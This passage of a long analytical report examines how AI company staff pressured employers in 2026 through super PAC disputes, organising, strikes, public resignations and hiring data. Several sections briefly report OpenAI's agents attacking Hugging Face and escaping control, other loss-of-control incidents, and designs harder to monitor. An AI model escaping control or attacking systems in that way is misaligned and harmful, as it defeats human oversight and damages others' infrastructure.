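LTF could manage without the second gift. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that it had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after moving $20 million to two affiliated groups. Sledge's analysis of election filings for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that the LTF network had $34 million in cash and had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network was holding more unspent money than the Brockmans had withheld. LTF also had other rich donors, and a donor, like a job applicant, may be replaceable.

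#### OpenAI's change of position in Illinois

Staff pressure may have mattered more in a dispute over a bill. Employees had told OpenAI they were disappointed by its support for Illinois's SB 3444, a liability shield. OpenAI then dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a binding audit bill that became law. This case is more relevant than Brockman's donation to the question of refusing work that shields companies from regulation.

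But OpenAI had other reasons to change course. SB 3444 was making no progress, and Anthropic was campaigning against it. The industry's push for a favorable federal law was also failing. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Lehane turned to state laws as a backup, a plan he calls "reverse federalism". If several large states adopt similar rules, those rules can become the model for a national law. A company that wanted one predictable standard could have taken this position without any pressure from employees.

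LTF's public positions moved in the same direction. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the legislature had passed it, and LTF endorsed New York's RAISE Act, although it had spent millions opposing Bores, the act's sponsor. A year earlier, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. However, a group gives up little by endorsing a bill that has already passed, and Transformer notes that LTF kept funding the campaigns of candidates opposed to strict regulation.

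### How LTF's candidates fared

LTF spent most heavily in primaries, where it thought advertising would do more to make candidates known and influence their views on AI. It spent $27.38 million on them, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office reproduced.

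These were some of the network's most prominent contests of 2026:

| Contest | What the network did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost, with about 35% to Micah Lasher's 39% |
| South Carolina, Senate | With a closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st District and North Carolina's 1st District | Spent more than $500,000 supporting Republicans Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout | Both lost |
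| Florida's 25th District | Spent more than $300,000 on Democrat Jared Moskowitz during the primaries | Moskowitz won |

Bores's defeat is weaker evidence of LTF's power than it looks. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* explains that Lasher was always the favourite. He had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much for Bores as LTF spent against him. Some observers thought LTF's attacks had only made Bores better known, and Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from AI companies.

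The November results were worse for LTF. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that Graham lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps to fund, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation), citing WIRED, reports that dozens of LTF's candidates won, mostly in races they were expected to win, while most of those in competitive races lost.

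A national swing against the Republicans explains much of this. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency industry lost expensive races too. Voters' dislike of AI may also have contributed, since 56% told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their decision. OpenAI's employees can claim little credit for these losses, because LTF had enough cash without the missing $25 million.

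The employees who backed Guardrails Alliance had a more direct influence. The group spent more than $1 million against Flint and a similar sum against Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, and both lost. If the employees paid everything they had promised, they covered perhaps a tenth of what the group spent on the two races.

Election results also measure only part of what LTF is trying to achieve. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the tech industry, thinks LTF wants to frighten legislators out of regulating technology companies at all. That could work even if LTF's candidates lose, because a cautious legislator may drop a bill before LTF spends anything to oppose it. LTF says it will spend again in the 2028 campaign.

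### Organising instead of leaving

OpenAI's staff won these limited concessions without threatening to stop work. In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that AI company employees could achieve more if they organised and were prepared to strike.

US labour law protects concerted activity, meaning joint action by two or more employees over working conditions, even if they have no union. A company may not fire employees for joining a group that takes such action, talking to its members or planning demands together. It also may not fire them for striking over working conditions, but it can hire replacements during the strike and then refuse to take strikers back because their jobs are filled. The main federal law, the National Labor Relations Act, does not cover supervisors, so a researcher who manages a team may have no protection.

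Workers can also form an official union by winning a majority in a secret ballot. The company must then bargain with them in good faith, though it doesn't have to agree to anything. However, the union faces tighter limits on campaigning about matters outside the workplace. Alexander doesn't expect AI staff to form official unions, because informal groups give them more freedom.

The protection covers only demands about working conditions. Alexander thinks many safety demands would qualify, including those for whistleblower protections, audits and the staffing of safety teams. Demands about recursive self-improvement might also qualify, because it would automate researchers' jobs. The argument that AI could destroy the workplace along with everything else probably wouldn't, because in his account a general disaster counts legally only if it would damage working conditions more than it damaged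 everything else.

On that reading, the law would do little to protect people who strike over lobbying. A bill that cancels state AI laws is mainly a political matter, and an executive's private donation has even less to do with employees' working conditions. Staff might have a better case if they opposed a specific part of such a bill, such as one that removed state protections for whistleblowers at their own company.

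Alexander thinks AI researchers get more leverage from their scarcity than from legal protection. He estimates that a good researcher is worth tens of millions of dollars to an employer and is nearly impossible to replace, so if a dozen leading researchers threatened to walk out, the company would negotiate whether or not the law required it. Firing dozens of strikers would also make national news.

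He also expects organised staff to help executives who want to be careful. Suppose OpenAI asked its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design whose workings would be harder to monitor, because Anthropic might otherwise build one first. OpenAI's employees could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike to prevent it. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one first. Executives who made such a deal would face closer scrutiny under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A staff group could also make a company's promises more believable, because employees would notice when it broke them.

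The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff helps employees who want to organise, and is looking at ways to do more. Alexander suggests that such groups could demand that companies disclose more about how they divide computing power between projects, or could hold companies to specific promises. None of his examples concerns lobbying, but staff could similarly demand to see draft bills before their company circulates them. That would have helped at Anthropic, where employees had little chance to object to the federal draft before it leaked.

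#### Objections to the plan

The legal protections may be weak in practice. Kate Andrias, a labour-law professor at Columbia who supports organising, warns in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that employers can delay recognising a union for months or years. The penalties for illegally firing organisers are close to nonexistent. Only 1.3% of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union, partly because many are well paid and identify with their company's mission.

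Rare skills didn't protect the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October either. Alexander says the accusation that they leaked information about experiments with looped transformers now appears to be false, and that a union might have made the company more careful. A company may be far more reluctant to dismiss fifty researchers at once, so the plan depends on reaching that number before the company finds out who is organising. Lobbyists and communications staff are easier to replace than researchers, and would probably need researchers to strike on their behalf.

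The agreement between staff at different companies has legal and practical problems. Alexander admits that his looped-transformer example may be borderline legal, especially if it looked like a secret arrangement between the two chief executives. He would welcome borderline cases anyway, partly because a trial might last longer than it takes to build human-level AI. This reason is weak for employees who expect to need a job and a legal defence in three years. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could also build the model that the other two companies had refused to build. Alexander accepts this, but hopes governments could extend an agreement to the rest of the industry.

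The strikers' position may also weaken over time. Alexander thinks AI systems could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. If he is right, employees should organise quickly. But a company that expects the same thing has a reason to stall negotiations until it needs them less.

### Project Maven and the union effort at Google DeepMind

Technology workers have changed a major company's decision without a recognised union. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used machine learning to interpret video from drones. According to Andrias, they wrote an open letter, raised the matter at staff meetings and planned their protests in an online group. Google later said it would let its contract for the project expire.

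Staff campaigning against Maven could focus on a single contract and see whether Google renewed it. Opponents of lobbying usually lack such a clear target, because lobbying consists of many private meetings and drafts, and a company can drop one bill while promoting a similar one elsewhere. The victory over Maven did not settle Google's relationship with the military. In April more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse any classified work for the Pentagon, because they wanted to be sure that Google's AI would not be used for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

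UK-based workers at Google DeepMind later decided to unionise, partly because they were concerned about the company supplying AI to militaries. Andrias treats the effort as part of a wider movement to give technology workers a say in what they build. It is still at an early stage, whereas the Maven campaign ended with a decision by the company. It also covers staff in only one country. An American union can normally bargain only with its own members' employer, while unions in much of Western Europe can bargain for a whole industry.

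Formal bargaining has had more encouraging results in Hollywood, where writers and actors went on strike and won rules on how studios may use AI with their scripts, voices and likenesses. But they were defending their own work, which labour law protects best, whereas AI researchers who struck over a pre-emption clause would be making a demand on the public's behalf.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

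In July 2026, about a thousand AI company workers asked the US government for regulation in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike the OpenAI staff who had questioned Lehane, they bypassed their employers. They did not make their work conditional on the government's answer, unlike Alexander's strikers.

Two months later, on 9 September, OpenAI made a similar request. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. The letter's influence is hard to judge because Lehane was writing after the attack on Hugging Face and just after Jacob Coxon's very public resignation from Anthropic. OpenAI had also begun to support stricter state laws before the letter appeared.

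The companies made further commitments that month on slowing development, including a promise to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Astral Codex Ten urges staff to hold the companies to this promise by demanding a date for full access. With a date, employees could check whether the promise had been kept.

Congress had still not passed a national law by December. Broad agreement that regulation was needed also did not settle what a law should contain. Anthropic could ask for binding rules and still circulate a draft that would override much of what three states had enacted. A thousand signatures in favour of regulation gave employees no say over that draft, and those who wanted to change it had to object to particular clauses.

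## What do public resignations achieve?

On 8 September 2026, two months after AI company workers published *Pacing the Frontier*, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry.

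### Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, translates much of his thread, including his comparison of the two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

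He was hopeful that American companies could agree on a slower pace. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He also asked other researchers to consider using the moment to demand different conditions, which they could do without resigning.

Leaving cost him money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he quit after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value, which helps to answer the suspicion that warnings about AI are advertisements for it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company too, so those shares gave him a reason to keep quiet.

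Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was afraid of what it might do later under pressure. He therefore gave regulators an account of what the people building the technology believe about it, but no misconduct to investigate.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he considered today's models low risk but worried about future ones that could repeatedly improve themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that a second current employee backed Coxon.

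Hubinger's reply shows that someone can speak bluntly about the risks while working at a frontier company. But he was replying to Coxon, who had just quit. If Coxon had stayed, Hubinger might not have spoken out that week, or to so many people.

Mills counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's post by the following evening, and Alberto soon reported 140 million views and 700,000 likes in *The Singularity Paradox*. PBS reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but one person can view a post several times, so the number of people may be lower. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in Fortune that more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023. He thought Coxon's post differed from those warnings more in its reach and the political conditions at the time than in its argument.

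### What the Hugging Face attack had already started

OpenAI's agents had done much to create those conditions in July, when their attack on Hugging Face gave the public a concrete example of AI systems escaping control. Coxon himself called the attack a warning shot that had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

Several of the changes people might credit to Coxon came before he resigned. Obernolte and Trahan had already introduced the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the day after he resigned, but a company would normally need more than a day to settle a policy that important.

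The legal action that followed was also mainly about the attack. Thezvi reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over it, and that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent the company a subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents and loss of control of their models. Coxon's post may have added to the pressure on these officials, but they had good reason to act without it.

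A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on "rogue AI" and attacks by AI agents. The title points to the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Josh Hawley displayed a slide about it. One spectator, whose account thezvi reprints, was impressed by how much the senators knew about the attack. According to the spectator, all of them wanted new legislation and tougher liability for developers, and one asked whether Congress should simply ban recursive self-improvement. The spectator was an AI safety enthusiast describing a small part of Congress, so the account is weak evidence of how Congress as a whole would vote.

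Other reactions followed Coxon's post more directly. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before, so the post may have affected his timing more than his opinions. WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) credits the resignation with prompting Dario Amodei and other chief executives to call for slower development.

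Campaigners also found it easier to see legislators. Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, went to Washington to meet one representative and ended up answering questions from about six. Thezvi attributes this new interest to both events. Representative Greg Casar, one of the legislators who took up the issue, was already worried after reading a book on the subject.

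Polls give the best evidence that Coxon's resignation had its own effect. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, in figures thezvi discusses alongside the resignation. A viral post more easily explains such a sudden rise than an attack two months earlier, though companies had disclosed new incidents since the attack. Even after the rise, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

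Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Another national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Without earlier figures for comparison, these polls can't show how many people changed their minds because of Coxon.

Most likely, the attack made politicians and voters receptive, and Coxon gave them a reason to pay attention that week. A year earlier, the same post might have had about as much effect as previous warnings. Coxon's post had no obvious effect on Anthropic's lobbying. The company was still promoting its draft federal bill when the text leaked in October.

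### The OpenAI departures of 2024

An earlier group of resignations led to a smaller but much clearer change. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and said publicly that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week without making that accusation and later founded his own company. Daniel Kokotajlo had quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

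OpenAI required departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company, or lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, a podcast recorded soon after Leike left, questions whether such a term should be legal.

In May that year, journalists exposed the agreements. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and began releasing former staff from their promises. Anthropic had used milder terms, mostly in severance agreements. In a statement on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, it said that nobody had risked vested shares by criticising the company. It also said it was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

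Resignations alone didn't end OpenAI's practice of having departing employees sign agreements that restricted what they could say, because people had been leaving under those terms without any public scandal. Ending it took someone who refused to sign and reporters who obtained the documents. The demand was also easy to meet, because letting former employees talk caused OpenAI some embarrassment, whereas slowing down could have made it lose its lead.

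The concession probably helped later critics. Coxon attacked OpenAI before an audience of millions while still holding its shares. Under the old terms, he would have had to choose between criticizing the company and keeping his shares.

### Leaving Google over chips and a Pentagon contract

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google after Coxon left Anthropic. His team at Google DeepMind was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. In the announcement that thezvi quotes, he said he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues. He accused nobody of misconduct and objected only to the effects his own work would have.

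How much his resignation delayed the chips depends on how easily Google could replace him. Other engineers also learned from his announcement that a colleague considered such work wrong.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind for a different reason. According to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he objected to Google's AI contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner later wrote a long essay about what he had tried before leaving.

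In January 2026, after federal immigration officers had shot people dead, he began by looking for a way to make Google stop serving the agencies involved. He reasoned that Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, because a few people who are very hard to replace drive its AI teams. He thought ten of those people, or even one, might be enough, and he had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

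When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, Turner gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic limits. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language, which reached Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't believe Dean used his full influence against the deal Google signed in April.

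Turner's theory may be right, but his campaign didn't test it. Neither Dean nor any comparable figure is known to have threatened to leave. Turner quit after Google had signed, too late to change the company's decision. A credible threat from someone important would have been most useful a few weeks earlier.

Coxon's case suggests a limit to the theory. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and was surely easier to replace than Google's leading scientists, yet he attracted far more attention than most senior people who had left. Being hard to replace gives a person power over their employer, but winning over the public depends more on timing and a clear story, so a former employee with little bargaining power may still persuade people.

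### The argument over quitting or staying

Coxon's success strengthened the case for quitting. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander argued against that case in a post called *Against SURA*. He used SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that companies, employees and countries worried about AI must stop building it even if their rivals carry on. On this view, employees should quit whether they work on safety or on making models more powerful, and even if they think their company is better than the others.

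The dispute had been growing for months. In June, on the podcast Doom Debates, Holly Elmore had called Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic, as Shapira recounts in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Alexander's main critic in the autumn was Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarised and answered the post on his blog, thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

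Alexander divides the possible futures into Plan A, in which governments agree on a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else, including a race in which companies try to make their systems safe as they go. He would prefer Plan A but doesn't expect it to happen, and he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on carrying out Plan C well. That requires companies full of people who understand the danger. If all those people quit and no pause follows, the race continues with less careful staff.

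Mowshowitz concedes that a pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that Plan C would suffer if every worried employee left. But he thinks a few more resignations could easily help under either plan, because they would raise the alarm and many worried employees would remain. He also considers it wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if somebody else would do it anyway.

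Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks an excellent version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong objected to this optimism, and found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone during a lead of 6 to 12 months. A good safety researcher who quits may give up a real chance to prevent disaster if Alexander is right, but gives up much less if Habryka is right.

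Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that quitting while raising the alarm works. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that it can, but it is the most successful example. Alberto says many others have left the industry for similar reasons unnoticed. The next person to resign will probably reach a much smaller audience than Coxon did, especially if such announcements become routine.

Alexander later wrote in Astral Codex Ten that "the latest argument", probably this one, had put him in touch with organisers on both sides but had not settled the matter. He encouraged people who stay to organise, and advised those who leave to do it as publicly as Coxon did, or to threaten to quit first and see what they can get. He recommended they talk to Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice. Companies can check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, and they readily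 suspect anyone who had already complained about it.

### Resigning over lobbying

None of the people described here gave lobbying as their reason for leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 because of its move into advertising. She feared that the company's need for revenue would lead it to break its own rules. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to CNN (2026), he didn't say why he left, and Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. A letter that vague doesn't give colleagues or legislators anything specific to demand.

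Turner's case comes closest to a lobbyist's, because he left over a corporate decision rather than the danger of the technology. But he objected to what Google agreed to sell to a government, while a lobbyist works on the rules governments may impose on Google. O'Callahan's reasoning is easier to apply. A lobbyist could also like the company and its staff, conclude that a particular pre-emption clause would do harm, and decline to help pass it.

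Alexander argues that people worried about AI should stay at the companies to make it safer. His argument gives little support to a lobbyist who works to weaken audits or incident reports, because weakening them makes that harder.

A departing lobbyist would have less bargaining power than a leading researcher, but might know more that the public can't find out. Mikhail Samin's claim about what Anthropic's lobbyists tell officials in private, for example, relies on a source he won't name. A former member of the policy team who made such a claim under their own name, with dates and drafts, would give journalists and legislators something to check. Confidentiality agreements might prevent this, and company lawyers also have a professional duty to keep their client's secrets.

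Former researchers have used the freedom they gained by leaving to argue publicly for the kinds of rules that shielding work is meant to weaken. Kokotajlo testified at the Senate hearing on rogue AI. Turner sent the hearing a statement calling for whistleblower protections, rapid incident reports, containment that begins during training, and real liability for developers.

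## Does the pressure change who the companies can hire?

Wiblin's case for public pressure rests partly on his claim that AI companies fear a bad reputation will cost them staff.

If he is right, more candidates should reject a company's offers after a scandal, more employees should leave, and more of those who leave should join rivals with better reputations. The company might also have to pay more than its rivals for the same work, and surveys of students and researchers should show people avoiding it because of its conduct. Most of the public data covers engineers and researchers, and it doesn't separate the effect of reputation from the effects of money and success.

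### Signs that the companies worry

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their risks to investors. Anthropic's October 2026 filing listed possible failure to keep key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and disagreement over the company's political positions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds Dario Amodei's reputation to the list. These disclosures fit Wiblin's account but are weak evidence for it, because lawyers put almost every conceivable danger into such documents, and Anthropic's risks filled 93 of 335 pages.

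Amodei's own recruiting is better evidence that he thinks reputation matters. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that once a few candidates have done this, rivals become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail" (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). In 2024 he put the number at about five, after which "the other company gets really sick of it" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*).

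Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and the passage both reporters quote identifies the practice only as "X", so outsiders can't check it. But the method is plausible, and it doesn't depend on a shortage of candidates. A company that fills every vacancy can still learn that its lobbying put off five people it wanted. Candidates who reject OpenAI over its links with Leading the Future could use the same method if they tell the company why.

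### Retention and moves between companies

The most widely quoted figures on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million professionals. SignalFire (2025) ranked Anthropic first among the main AI companies, with 80% of recruits still there after two years. Google DeepMind kept 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%, according to Fortune (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, describes OpenAI's rate as normal for a large technology company.

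These figures are too old to reflect the disputes of 2026. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that the people in the sample joined between 2021 and early 2023, so the two years over which their retention was measured had ended by early 2025, before Leading the Future existed. The period includes the May 2024 resignations from OpenAI's safety teams, but a retention rate close to the industry norm gives no sign of a wider exodus.

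SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire's researchers expected some of this, because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. If the ratios compare the number of people who moved, rather than the share of each company's engineers, company size could explain much of the difference. If a company with 5,000 engineers and one with 500 each lost 1% of their engineers to the other in a year, 50 people would move one way and five the other. The ratio would be 10 to 1, even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch.

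Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results, which the table shows beside SignalFire's.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits of 2021 to early 2023 who stayed two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
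| Research and engineering hires for each departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 3 in 2025 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | Not given |
| Share of people leaving DeepMind in the past year who went there (Zeki) | 25% | 14% | – | 21% |

Anthropic leads on every measure and has the strongest reputation for safety, as Wiblin would predict. But the number of hires for each departure is a poor measure of whether staff are unhappy. Two companies with 1,000 researchers each could both lose 50 in a year. If one hired 1,100 people and the other hired 100, their ratios would be 22 to 1 and 2 to 1, even though their staff were equally likely to leave.

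Google DeepMind's ratio has fallen from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. Five current and former employees told Nolan that the recent departures were due to rich offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that would become valuable when those companies went public. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research and moved more of its people to work on products. The employees' reasons did not include lobbying or the Pentagon contract that Alex Turner opposed.

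Turner thinks Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, might have stopped that contract by threatening to leave. Dean did leave Google in August, and he and three colleagues founded a start-up called Discovery Loop. Nolan doesn't connect his departure with the contract.

OpenAI, meanwhile, kept attracting famous researchers through months of scandal. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, joined in June 2026, soon after OpenAI's staff had confronted Chris Lehane about the super PAC. Lilian Weng returned at the end of July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. She went to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). These hires show that the scandals hadn't made leading researchers ashamed to join OpenAI, though they don't show how many less famous candidates said no.

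### Job offers and graduates

Refusals should show up most directly in the share of job offers that candidates accept. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) puts Anthropic's acceptance rate at 88% for technical jobs and 95% for sales and other go-to-market jobs. Comparable figures for its rivals are hard to find. Anthropic's figures date from July 2025, over a year before Jacob Coxon resigned and the company's draft federal bill leaked.

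Even a sharp fall since then would need careful interpretation, because acceptance rates change a lot without any scandal. In surveys by the research company Gartner (2026), the share of candidates who accepted their latest offer fell from 85% in late 2023 to 48% in late 2025. But the trend may depend on who is surveyed, since Interview Query's *Your Odds of Getting the Offer Have Never Been Lower* found that candidates declined 27.2% of reported offers in 2024 but only 23.1% in 2026. A fair test would therefore compare an AI company with similar employers over the same months.

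Figures on graduates are also poor evidence of a boycott. SignalFire (2026) reports that 2025 graduates of the top 20 American computer science programmes were 45% less likely than those of a few years earlier to take an engineering job at a large technology company. It attributes the drop to a shortage of jobs, since those companies hired about 65% fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019, and says many graduates started companies instead. The 12 employers in the comparison include Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

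In *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a column in the student newspaper the Daily Bruin, Amelia Zai cited Coxon's resignation and urged researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles to consider the harm their work with AI companies might do. But a doctoral student she interviewed doubted that superintelligence was near, and thought somebody else would build the next chatbot if OpenAI didn't. We can't tell from a column with a few interviews how many students would turn down a job at an AI company. A survey asking people who held offers from two AI companies why they chose one over the other would be far more useful.

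### Pay, shares and computing power

OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees shares worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI*, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that this was 34 times the average for comparable technology companies in the year before they went public. A critic could argue that OpenAI pays this much to make up for a bad reputation.

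But Anthropic's staff have become at least as rich. At the price set for its November 2026 share sale, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, Fore reports. That reflects several years' growth rather than one year's pay, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million. Still, an employer with a good reputation for safety can also make its staff very wealthy. The simplest explanation for both figures is that investors value the companies highly and few people can do the work.

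The strongest sign that reputation matters is that Anthropic kept its staff in 2025 even though Amodei refused to match Meta's highest salaries. Employees who turn down higher salaries presumably value something else, but some may have stayed for their shares rather than the mission, and retention alone doesn't show which. According to Exame, shares that Anthropic granted in 2023, when they were worth $100,000, had risen to about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before dilution and limits on selling.

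Researchers also choose employers for computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical ideas. The most successful companies can usually offer more of all three. If OpenAI released a much better model a month after a political scandal, applications might rise even though the scandal had put some people off.

The share sale makes Anthropic's recent history especially hard to interpret. The draft bill leaked in October, and the company went public in November. A candidate who disliked the bill might have accepted a job anyway because of the coming sale, and one who joined in December may have cared about neither. In 2027 some employees will probably leave because they can afford to, and critics may be tempted to count them as protesters.

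Anthropic has also grown too quickly for a two-year retention rate to cover most of its present staff. It had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and about 5,300 when it filed to go public, so at least four in five had been there for less than two years. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That figure reflects recent hiring rather than quick departures.

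### Lobbyists and policy staff

None of these figures shows whether the companies struggle to hire lobbyists. Zeki's sample leaves out managers, executives and all non-technical staff. SignalFire (2026) breaks down the workforce of six frontier companies by function and finds that lawyers and other legal staff make up 2.3% of it, a higher share than at the technology giants. But it has no separate category for policy, and most company lawyers work on contracts, copyright and similar matters.

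Anthropic's acceptance rate for sales and similar jobs was 95%, and non-technical candidates were, if anything, less likely than engineers to say no. This is only weak evidence of how lobbyists would behave, because people who sell software aren't choosing whether to weaken a law. Anthropic's rising lobbying budget also suggests that it has found people to do the work, though it may be paying them more than before.

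US law requires organisations that lobby Congress to file public quarterly reports naming the individual lobbyists. A researcher could follow those names over several years to see whether lobbyists left AI companies sooner after a scandal than lobbyists at drug companies or banks did. The reports wouldn't include people who refused an offer, or most of the lawyers who draft bills and the staff who design advertising campaigns. Data on advertised salaries and how long vacancies stay open would fill some of the gap.

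No one has yet tested Wiblin's claim for the jobs that matter most to this dispute. It may well be true of researchers but false of lobbyists. A researcher who wants to benefit humanity has a reason to care what the employer stands for, whereas many professional lobbyists expect to represent clients they disagree with.

### Facebook, tobacco and polluting industries

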